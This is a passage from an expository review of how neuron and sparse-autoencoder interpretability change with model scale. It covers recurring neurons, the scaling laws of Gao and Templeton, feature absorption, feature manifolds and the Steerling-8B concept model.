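Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth as a competition for clean neurons. They assume that a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, $N$. They rank the features by importance, meaning how much each one helps to lower the loss, and assume that importance falls with rank $r$ as

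$$w_r \propto r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1.$$

Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, measured at the neuron that isolates it best. The score is the share of that neuron's variance that comes from the feature, divided by the share that comes from everything else. If the feature accounts for three quarters of the variance, its score is 3.

The benefit of isolation is logarithmic. If the feature and the interference both follow bell curves, and the feature has a variance of 1, reading the neuron reduces the uncertainty about the feature to a variance of $1/(1+s_r)$. The resulting saving in prediction loss is proportional to $\log(1+s_r)$, so each feature is worth

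$$w_r \log(1+s_r).$$

Raising the score from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10. Making an unclear feature fairly clear therefore adds more than making a clear feature even clearer.

The budget is linear. The total variance of all the activations is proportional to the number of neurons, and every neuron has some noise that the network can't remove. A feature's score can't exceed its variance in the neuron divided by that noise, so the scores together can't exceed a constant times $N$:

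$$\sum_r s_r \le \kappa N.$$

The best way to spend this budget is to make a little extra isolation equally valuable for every feature that gets any. The value of a little extra isolation is the derivative of the benefit, $w_r/(1+s_r)$, and setting it to the same constant for all these features gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0.$$

Beyond the cutoff rank $r_0$, features get no isolation and stay mixed together. Adding up the scores shows how far the budget reaches:

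$$\int_1^{r_0} s_r\,dr \;\approx\; \frac{r_0^{\beta}}{\beta-1} \;=\; \kappa N.$$

The approximation holds when $r_0$ is large. The cutoff rank is therefore proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$.

A feature produces a matching pair of neurons if its score is above a threshold in both models. The interference differs between the models, so only the shared feature makes the two neurons correlate. If the feature has score $s$ in both models, the correlation is $s/(1+s)$. The last rank with a score above a fixed threshold is a fixed fraction of $r_0$, so the number of recurring neurons also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, and the exponent $\alpha$ is $1/\beta$.

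The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which $\beta = 2$ and a feature needs a score of 3 to count as recurring. The larger network has about four times as many neurons, which doubles the cutoff rank from 100 to 200.

| Feature rank | Score, smaller network | Correlation | Score, larger network | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 0.99 | 399 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.94 |
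| 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the number of recurring features, from 50 to 100. Every feature already above the threshold becomes cleaner, and the average score of the recurring features rises from about 195 to 395. The newest features start at the threshold, so they are no cleaner than the weakest ones in the smaller network.

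In general, the average score of recurring features should grow as $N^{1-1/\beta}$. The total isolation left for the remaining neurons grows only as $N^{1/\beta}$, while their number grows almost in proportion to $N$, so their average should fall. Dravid and colleagues call this divergence neuron polarization.

The power law is consistent with this explanation but is a weak test of it. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 require a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2, and nobody has measured $\beta$ separately. Any exponent below 1 would fit, because the explanation assumes $\beta$ is above 1. The theory of discrete skills has the same weakness, since it also depends on the unmeasured slope of a ranked list.

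Dravid and colleagues also ran simulations, in which the matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents to within about 0.05. But they had built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial neurons, so the simulations show that matching can find isolated features, not that real networks divide their capacity in this way. The prediction about polarization is a better test, because the counts don't determine polarization.

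### Are recurring neurons cleaner?

Nobody can measure the isolation score in a real model, because the model's features aren't known. For language models, Dravid and colleagues used a substitute based on the tokens that a neuron promotes. Each neuron writes a fixed direction into the model's activations, and each token in the vocabulary has a direction that raises its probability. They computed the cosine between the neuron's direction and every token's direction, and checked whether a few tokens stood out.

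Their measure, excess kurtosis, is 0 for a bell curve and large when a distribution has a few extreme values. For example, if the cosines for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve, except for 50 tokens that lie ten standard deviations above the average, the excess kurtosis is about 7.7, even though those 50 tokens are only 0.1% of the vocabulary.

In Pythia, the average kurtosis of recurring neurons rose with model size, while the average for the other neurons fell and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 had the same pattern. Matching favours neurons with a clear signal, which could explain why recurring neurons are more selective at any one size. This selection effect less obviously explains why the gap grows with model size.

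Kurtosis is only a rough guide to whether a neuron is monosemantic. In the example, it would be just as high if half of the 50 tokens were words for colours and the other half were closing brackets. It would be low for a neuron that responded only to false statements but didn't promote particular words. Kurtosis also describes the neuron's output, not what activates it.

Vocabulary can't be used to judge neurons in image models, so Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4 instead. They gave it the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where in each image the neuron was active, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. They did this for five groups of 100 recurring neurons and five groups of 100 other neurons at each model size. In larger OpenCLIP models, GPT-5.4 judged a larger share of the recurring neurons monosemantic and a smaller share of the others. DINOv2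 and the image generators followed the same trend.

To check the judge, they showed it ten new images after the first 20 and asked which would activate the neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is reasonable, but the test was fairly easy, since half of the images activated the neuron strongly and the rest came from the weaker half of the collection. The check also used only the smallest OpenCLIP model, so GPT-5.4 might be a better or worse judge of neurons in the larger ones. Whether a neuron has one meaning also depends on how broad a concept may be. For example, a neuron for cats and dogs has one meaning rather than two if "mammal" counts as a concept.

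Recurring neurons also became more specialised as models grew. For every recurring neuron in Pythia, Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that activated it most and noted what kind of text each came from. They scored each kind of text by dividing its share of these passages by its share of the test text. Code makes up 12% of the test text, so it would score 2 if it made up 24% of the top passages. The scores for code and mathematics rose with model size, and those for general prose and conversation fell. Randomly chosen other neurons didn't shift in this way. All Pythia models learned from the same text, so the shift can't be due to more code in the training data. The theory would explain the shift if specialised features rank lower in importance, because in the theory larger models isolate features further down the ranking.

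### The JavaScript neuron

Dravid and colleagues tested one recurring neuron more closely. It is in layer 16 of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the passages that activated it most were JavaScript. They took CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages that is about 6% JavaScript, and ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation. They then kept the highest-ranked functions until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection.

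For comparison, they did the same with a neuron from the same layer that had no match in the other model, though a language model had also labelled its top passages as related to JavaScript. They then trained the largest GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on new JavaScript. F1 averages the share of the selection that is JavaScript and the share of all the JavaScript that the selection contains.

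| Further training text | F1 | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Chosen by the other neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Chosen by the recurring neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

An F1 of 0.98 means that the selection contained almost all of the JavaScript and little else. The neuron works as a nearly perfect probe, although nobody trained it on labelled examples. It separates JavaScript well from the other five languages, including PHP, which is also used for web pages.

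The further training is a weaker test of selectivity. The text selected using the other neuron contained hardly more JavaScript than randomly selected text, but training on it gave 62% of the improvement that real JavaScript gave over random functions. Much of the selected text was PHP, whose syntax is similar enough to JavaScript's that training on it helps.

The second neuron's failure matters more for the earlier studies. Both neurons appeared to be about JavaScript when judged by their top passages, but only one was when tested on a whole collection of code. Bills and colleagues also based their explanations on top passages, which may be why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in explanations that had looked convincing.

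The example is limited evidence about scale, though, because it covers only one neuron in one model. The researchers picked it because it was the most active of the recurring neurons labelled JavaScript, so it isn't typical. They didn't look for its counterparts in smaller Pythia models to see whether those were less selective. They also didn't switch it off to see whether Pythia got worse at writing JavaScript. In terms of the four meanings of quality, the concept is decodable and well separated, but nobody has shown that the model uses this neuron.

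### Poor averages and clearer neurons

The power law describes only how many neurons recur. Dravid and colleagues found a trend in proxy measures that suggests those neurons improve, but they did not fit a curve to it. If the law continues to hold, a developer could use it to estimate how many recurring neurons a larger model will have, but not how selective they will be or which concepts they will represent.

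The two trends could still explain why average explanations get worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a small model's neurons recur and have an average explanation score of 0.40, while the rest average 0.10. The overall average is 0.16. If the number of recurring neurons grows as the total number of neurons to the power 0.6, only about 4.2% recur in a model with fifty times as many neurons. Even if their average score rises to 0.60 and the other neurons stay at 0.10, the overall average falls to 0.12. The recurring neurons would have to average 1.53 to keep it at 0.16, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

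Zimmermann's result fits this account fairly well. If recurring neurons are a small and shrinking share of an image model, a sample of 85 units will contain few of them, and the average will mostly reflect the other units. Dravid's results would suggest that this average declines slightly as models grow. People's answers showed no effect of size, but a comparison of nine models of different designs might not reveal a small decline.

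Nobody has tested the account directly. Bills and colleagues didn't separate recurring neurons from others, and Dravid and colleagues didn't score explanations of neurons in language models of different sizes. Average scores may have fallen for other reasons, such as the greater depth of larger models or the limits of GPT-4. A direct test would use the same model to explain recurring and other neurons from every size of Pythia, matched by relative depth. It would score the explanations on ordinary text as well as on the passages that activate each neuron most.

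Olah attributed the valley to weaker models lacking room for proper concepts, and that explanation holds up better than the single curve he drew. In the capacity model, more neurons make each important feature cleaner, but the network also takes on more features than it can isolate. A neuron picked at random can therefore get harder to interpret while the neuron for a particular concept gets easier. Olah's account leaves out these added features. Neither trend bears on the second fall in his curve. The largest language models that Dravid and colleagues studied have about 30 billion parameters and are well below the strongest current systems. A neuron could also recur and promote only a few tokens, yet still stand for something that people have no word for.

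## Sparse autoencoders from GPT-2 to GPT-4

If most neurons mix several concepts, researchers may do better to look for directions that run across many neurons. Bills and colleagues searched for such directions in a single layer of GPT-2. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands or millions of them at once, without labelled examples. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations using only a few units at a time from a very large set. Each unit, or latent, may correspond to a concept the language model has learned.

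Researchers can scale up either the autoencoder or the language model it is trained on (the subject model). A larger autoencoder may pick out more of the concepts that a given subject model already has. Training autoencoders on increasingly large subject models tests whether larger models are harder to break down into concepts. Only experiments that vary the subject model are evidence about how concepts change as language models grow, but researchers have measured the effect of autoencoder size much more thoroughly.

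### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, studied GPT-2 small and a series of OpenAI models that share GPT-4's design, including GPT-4 itself. They took activations from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. For an activation $x$, their autoencoder computes

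$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The encoder subtracts a typical activation $b$ from the input $x$ and scores each of the $n$ latents on how well it matches what is left. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder has one direction per latent. It multiplies each of the $k$ scores by its latent's direction, then adds the results and $b$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts $b$, the encoder weights and the decoder directions to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$.

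As an invented example, suppose that activations have two dimensions, $b$ is zero and $k$ is 1. The four latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. For the activation (1, 2), the scores are 1, 2, −1 and 2.2. The encoder keeps only the largest score, so the decoder returns 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). The squared error is 0.16, compared with the activation's squared length of 5.

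Gao and colleagues divide the autoencoder's reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 1 means that the autoencoder does no better than guessing the average, and 0 means that it rebuilds every activation perfectly.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used an older design on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The encoder keeps every positive score, and training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores, so that few latents stay active. The penalty also shrinks the scores of the latents that do stay active. If a feature has a true strength of 1, training picks the score $f$ that minimises $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With a penalty $\lambda$ of 0.2, the score is 0.9. TopK avoids this shrinkage because it needs no penalty, but it forces every token to use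 exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated the text is.

Many latents in large autoencoders also go dead, meaning they stop activating during training. In Anthropic's largest autoencoder, 65% of the 34 million latents were dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% died when they took no steps to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and by training dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

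### The error law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues fitted two kinds of scaling law. For the first, they found that the lowest error reachable with a given amount of training compute followed a power law in compute, except for the smallest autoencoders. They consider this an unfair way to compare autoencoders of different sizes, because they care about the latents themselves, and having more latents makes a low error easier to reach. For the second, they trained autoencoders of each size until the error stopped falling, which shows the lowest error their method can reach at that size.

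Training to that point takes much more compute as the number of latents, $n$, grows. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so ten times as many latents need 4.5 times as many tokens. Since the compute per token also grows with $n$, total compute rises about 45-fold. Each latent still gets less training, because each token activates only $k$ of them. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the latents in a very large autoencoder would get almost no training data.

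Both kinds of law fitted much better with a floor, $e$, in the form $y = \alpha x^{\beta} + e$. The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, because a large enough autoencoder could in principle reconstruct any activation. They guess that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, down to plain noise. When they trained autoencoders on random noise with 768 dimensions, the exponent was −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, which have the same number of dimensions. At −0.04, ten times as many latents remove only 9% of the error, so if they are right, the error from noisy components would look like a floor over any range that is practical to test, even though more latents would keep reducing it.

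Gao and colleagues then fitted one formula for GPT-4 that covers both the number of latents $n$ and the number active at once, $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \log k \,-\, 0.017 \log n \,-\, 0.042 \log k \log n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \log k}.$$

The first term is a power law in $n$ whose exponent depends on $k$, and the second is the floor. At $k = 32$, the exponent is $-0.017 - 0.042 \times \log 32 = -0.163$, and the formula reduces to

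$$L = 0.199 + 1.49\,n^{-0.163}.$$

| Latents | Error at $k = 32$ | Part above the floor | Error at $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.220 | 0.336 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.356 | 0.157 | 0.277 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.299 | 0.100 | 0.231 |
| Floor | 0.199 | 0 | 0.177 |

With 32 active latents, making the autoencoder 128 times larger lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30. Halving the remaining error above the floor would take 71 times as many latents, or about 1.2 billion, and would still leave a quarter of the variation unexplained. Letting more latents be active also lowers the error, so an autoencoder with 131,072 latents and $k = 128$ has the same error as one with about 2.4 million latents and $k = 32$. But the formula only holds while $k$ is small, because rebuilding an activation becomes trivial once $k$ approaches its number of dimensions.

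The bottom row of sizes is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues did train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, but they ran out of compute before its error stopped falling. They therefore couldn't include it in the series or use it as a clean test of whether its error could be predicted from those of the smaller autoencoders.

### What happens when the subject model grows

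Gao and colleagues tested the effect of the subject model by training autoencoders, with $k$ fixed at 32, on models of several sizes from the GPT-4 series. Autoencoders for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their scaling exponents were also worse, so each increase in latents reduced the error less.

A worse exponent matters more as the target error gets lower. Suppose the error above the floor is $1.5\,n^{-0.20}$ for a small subject model and $1.5\,n^{-0.15}$ for a large one. To reduce that error to 0.2, the large model needs about 29 times as many latents as the small one (680,000 instead of 24,000). To reduce it to 0.1, the large model needs about 91 times as many (69 million instead of 760,000).

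The comparison shows that an autoencoder of fixed size explains less of a larger model, so a researcher who finds fewer clear concepts in a larger model can't assume that it has fewer. Larger models may well contain more concepts, but the same result would follow if they had more concepts active on each token, since $k$ stayed at 32 throughout. It could also come from a larger share of unstructured activity.

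Gao and colleagues also measured how much of GPT-4's ability the autoencoder preserves. They replaced the model's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from the 16-million-latent autoencoder and let the remaining layers run as usual. The next-token loss rose to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The more common way to report this result makes it look much better. It compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the whole layer to zero, and on that scale the same autoencoder scores 98.2%. If a model's loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 12.0 when the layer is set to zero, a reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.18 would score 98.2%. But that loss is 9% higher than normal, and by Kaplan's compute law, a model trained with about a sixth of the compute would do as well. The model clearly makes some use of what the autoencoder fails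 to rebuild.

### Whether lower error means better concepts

An autoencoder can have a very low error without revealing any structure in the activations. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of unlimited latents with only one active at a time, where every possible activation could have its own latent and be rebuilt perfectly. In two dimensions, a close approximation takes very few latents. With 100 evenly spaced directions and $k = 1$, the average squared error is 0.03% of the squared length, yet each latent indicates only that the activation lies between two angles. The slow progress on random noise suggests that covering the space in this way isn't what explains the scaling law for real activations, but it doesn't show that the latents match concepts people would recognise.

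They therefore used three measures of the latents themselves, mostly on GPT-2 small. The first used probes on 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a review is positive, whether a text is in a particular language or whether a person is a journalist. For each task, they tried every latent as the probe's only input and recorded the lowest loss. This loss should be low if the autoencoder has a latent for the concept.

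Picking the best latent gives larger autoencoders an advantage, because they have more chances to contain a lucky match. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because on GPT-4 the scores kept improving during training while the number of latents stayed the same. They also beat the score from using the residual stream's own values, which was a loss of 0.600. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of 55%. Gao and colleagues call the measure quite noisy, and it depends on their own view of which concepts a model should have.

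Gao and colleagues wanted to penalise explanations that are too broad. For example, if a latent responds to "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "the word stop" covers every case in which the latent is active, so its recall is perfect. But if only 20 of 100 uses of "stop" follow "don't" or "can't", its precision is 0.2. Scores like those of Bills and colleagues depend mostly on recall and can miss this failure. Gao and colleagues instead built explanations from short word patterns. A program takes a passage that activates the latent, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which words in that ending can vary. These explanations are crude, but testing them takes little enough compute to measure both precision and recall.

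The third measure estimates how much of the output a latent affects. Gao and colleagues removed one latent at a time and recorded how the scores for all possible tokens changed over 16 positions. If a removal changes $m$ of the $M$ total scores equally and leaves the rest unchanged, the measure is $m/M$. By this measure, removing a latent affected 10% to 14% of the scores, whereas removing a single number from the residual stream affected about 60%. Gao and colleagues expect a real concept to have a narrow effect, though a concept such as "this text is in French" ought to affect a large part of the vocabulary.

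| Measure | More latents in total | More latents active at once |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Better | Better |
| Best single-latent probe | Generally better | Better, then worse |
| Word-pattern explanations | Generally better | Worse |
| Narrowness of effects | Generally better | Better, then worse |

Larger autoencoders tend to have better latents, which is fair evidence that reconstruction error is a useful guide to latent quality when $k$ is fixed. It is a bad guide to choosing $k$, because activating more latents lowers the error but makes the latents harder to explain. Gao and colleagues fitted scaling laws to the error but not to the other three measures, so their formula can be used to predict how well a larger autoencoder would reconstruct GPT-4's activations, but not how good its latents would be.

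Explanations in ordinary English support part of this. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B explain latents from autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, then tested whether a model could use each explanation to tell passages that activate the latent from passages that don't. They drew the activating passages from the full range of activation strengths. Explanations scored higher for autoencoders with more latents, and for all the autoencoders they scored far above explanations for neurons, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons on each token.

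The opposite trend appears when $n$ and $k$ rise together. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied embeddings that each represent a whole scientific abstract as one list of numbers. The error followed a power law in the number of latents, with exponents between −0.12 and −0.18. But explanations became less accurate as the autoencoders grew from 3,072 latents with 16 active to 9,216 with 64 active. O'Neill and colleagues think smaller autoencoders learn broader topics, which are easier to describe. Gao's results suggest that the larger $k$ was at least partly responsible.

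None of this involves a larger subject model. The only hint about larger models comes from Gao and colleagues, who observed informally that most latents in their GPT-2 autoencoders seemed interpretable even on randomly chosen passages, while a large fraction of what activated their GPT-4 latents didn't yet fit a single concept. They hope better methods and larger autoencoders will fix this.

### Concept frequency and autoencoder size

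Anthropic's experiments come closest to a rule for individual concepts. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders' training loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the researchers used this law to decide how long to train the largest one. They describe the loss as "only a proxy" for their goal of finding interpretable features.

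*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of the paper, explains how the researchers checked which concepts had a corresponding latent. They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), all with unambiguous one-word names. For each concept, they ran its name through Claude, took the five most active latents and had Claude describe what those latents respond to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept.

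The chance that an autoencoder had a latent for a concept rose along an S-shaped curve as the concept's frequency increased, so common concepts nearly always had one and rare concepts seldom did. Larger autoencoders had latents for rarer concepts. In all three autoencoders, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents that weren't dead. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by that number, the three curves nearly coincided.

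| Latents | Latents not dead | A concept has an even chance of a latent if it occurs about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 1.03 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

An autoencoder would therefore need about 50 million working latents to represent a concept that occurs once in 50 million tokens. If 65% of its latents die in training, as in the largest run, it has to start with about 143 million. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working latents.

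Templeton and colleagues suggest that the rule may come from Zipf's law, under which the $r$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/r$. If an autoencoder gives its $n$ latents to the $n$ most common concepts, the rarest one it covers has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. The agreement between the three autoencoders is good evidence for the rule within this range, but the team found the rule by looking at all three. A stricter test would estimate the curve from the two smaller autoencoders and use it to predict which elements and cities have latents in the largest.

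The rule predicts what an autoencoder will contain, but the language model can know concepts that the autoencoder lacks. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent in the largest autoencoder. The reconstruction can also carry information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City. A concept may lack a latent because the autoencoder rarely saw it or because Claude learned it poorly. It is unclear which, because the autoencoder's training text closely resembled Claude's own.

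Larger autoencoders also split concepts that smaller ones already have into more specific ones. The smallest autoencoder has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. Other latents are new, such as a group for earthquakes that has no counterpart in the smallest autoencoder. The number of latents is therefore a poor count of the concepts in a language model, because the level of detail depends on the autoencoder size the researcher chose.

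### Names that promise too much

Templeton and colleagues named latents after the passages that activate them most. Their best-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a review on a discussion forum, warns that such names give a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates this latent has nothing to do with the bridge.

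Latents are harder to interpret when they activate weakly. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that latents become less specific as activation weakens, and that the Golden Gate latent responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They argue that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found the same problem when explaining latents. Explanations based only on the passages with the strongest activations were precise but missed many of the weaker cases, while those based on the whole range of activations were sometimes too vague to be useful.

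As with probes, removing a latent gives better evidence that the model relies on it than forcing it on. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and set each active latent to zero in turn. Two latents, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, did the most to make "sad" more likely than "happy". This is direct evidence that the model uses those two concepts, though only in one sentence.

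A latent can also fail to activate when its concept is plainly present. One cause is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described in 2024. For example, an autoencoder might have one latent for Italian cities and another for Rome. It could activate both when Rome is mentioned, but it can activate only the Rome latent if it adds the "Italian city" direction to that latent's own. The reconstruction is just as good, but the Italian city latent no longer responds to Rome. If Rome accounts for 40% of all mentions of Italian cities, the Italian city latent now misses 40% of those mentions, even though everything that does activate it is still a mention of an Italian city.

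The Rome latent carries the information missing from the Italian latent, so reconstruction doesn't suffer and the problem doesn't show up in the reconstruction error. But that doesn't help someone who wants to use the Italian latent as a detector. A larger autoencoder may make the problem worse, because it has more specific latents to absorb the general ones. Chanin and colleagues found that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity was not enough to solve it. Templeton and colleagues say they struggled to measure how reliably a latent responds to its concept, so the extent of the problem in Claude is unknown. Their Golden Gate latent did pass a basic check by responding strongly to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

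### Unexplained error and curved features

Even good autoencoders leave much of the activations unexplained. Anthropic's three left up to 35% of the variation unexplained, and the minimum in Gao's formula is 20% at $k = 32$. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath describe two possible causes in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). There may be an enormous number of very rare features, which more latents would eventually find. Or the model may store some information in a form that a short sum of fixed directions can't capture, in which case scale won't help much.

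In 2024, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied this leftover error, which researchers call dark matter. They could predict about half of it from the original activation with a linear formula, and larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones. The error is therefore not just random noise from training. But either cause could produce a predictable error, so these results don't show how much of it consists of concepts.

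Michaud and colleagues studied features that need more than one dimension, which they call manifolds. A model might, for example, represent the time of year as a position on a circle. An autoencoder could cover the circle with a few latents, or with dozens that each respond to a small arc. The extra latents keep lowering the error a little, so training may assign them to finer slices of a common feature instead of to rare concepts.

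Their theory treats training as the division of $N$ latents among features. The $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, as in the theory of discrete skills, and giving it $n_i$ latents reduces its error to $n_i^{-\beta}$. The total error is smallest when one more latent would be equally useful for every feature, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

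If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is below 1. The latents spread out, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\alpha$ is larger, the most common features take a fixed share of all latents however many there are. The number of features found, $D$, then grows only as

$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an autoencoder with ten times as many latents learns only five times as many features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features because so many of the latents represented a single manifold.

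The scaling law for the error can't show which case applies, because the error follows a power law in both, falling as $N^{-\alpha}$ in the good case and $N^{-\beta}$ in the bad one. Gao's exponent of −0.163 at $k = 32$ could therefore mean that the autoencoder keeps finding new features at a steady rate, or that it is mostly splitting old ones.

Michaud and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres with many dimensions, the error kept falling beyond 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in strength, as the researchers think real features do, the error levelled off at about two latents per dimension. They consider this the strongest argument that the bad case doesn't occur in practice. They then checked Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. If many latents shared one manifold, their directions would nearly coincide,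 but very few did.

Michaud and colleagues' estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. In two Gemma Scope autoencoders, the frequency of latents fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, and they infer an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and favour the good case. Absorption and slicing would also distort the slopes, since they change how often latents are active. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

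### Latents compared with ordinary probes

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on real tasks. One task was to detect requests with harmful intent. Probes that used a few autoencoder latents did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the full activations, especially on kinds of request missing from the training examples. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

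This is strong evidence against using latents as detectors. A linear probe can use everything in the activations, including what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and doesn't need the autoencoder to have a latent for the right concept. But an autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to many kinds of programming error, from misspelled variables to division by zero, in Python, C and Scheme, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When they forced it on, Claude reported an error in correct code.

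Better autoencoders alone would not settle whether larger language models have better concepts. Researchers would need to apply the single-latent probes, explanations and removals to autoencoders for a whole family of subject models, and decide what to hold constant. If every autoencoder had the same number of latents, the larger models would look worse simply because their autoencoders explain less of them. Matching the reconstruction error instead would require far more latents for the larger models, and those latents would be more specific. Developers can avoid part of this difficulty by building named concepts into a model during training, so nobody has to recover them afterwards.

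## Models trained to use named concepts: Steerling-8B

A developer can choose concepts in advance and train a model to represent them, rather than search for concepts in a finished model. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B this way, with 8 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion training tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to four concept measures in smaller models of the same kind and compared the extrapolated curves with Steerling's results. None of the probe or neuron studies above held back a larger model for comparison, so this is a more direct test of whether concept quality follows a scaling law.

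### A library of 33,732 labels

Training on named concepts requires far more labelled text than people could produce by hand. Madsen and colleagues had a language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, tag 44 million short passages (chunks) from web pages, papers, mathematics and code. This produced roughly 500 million tags, which they grouped into 33,732 labels, nearly all of them topics. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

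The labels fit the text loosely. When Mistral rated how well they fitted new chunks, the average rating was 2.94 on a scale where 2 means a weak connection and 5 means the concept is central to the text.

People seem to find the names sensible. Annotators saw the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without its name. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and mostly noise in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated candidate names without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts.

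### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual

In an ordinary transformer, the last layer's activations for a token, $h$, go straight to the output layer. Steerling has a concept module in between, which splits them into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i.$$

Each known concept $i$ has a learned direction $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The known part $\hat{k}$ is the sum of these directions weighted by their activations. The unknown part $\hat{u}$ is computed the same way from another 101,196 unlabeled concepts that the model learns by itself. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what the other two parts don't capture.

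The output layer is linear, so the score of any possible next token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y,$$

where $W_y$ is the output layer's direction for that token. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the token "Wiley" has a score of 6.0, of which known concepts supply 3.5, unknown ones 1.5 and the residual 1.0. If 2.8 of the 3.5 comes from a concept for academic publishing, setting that concept to zero and leaving everything else fixed lowers the score to exactly 3.2.

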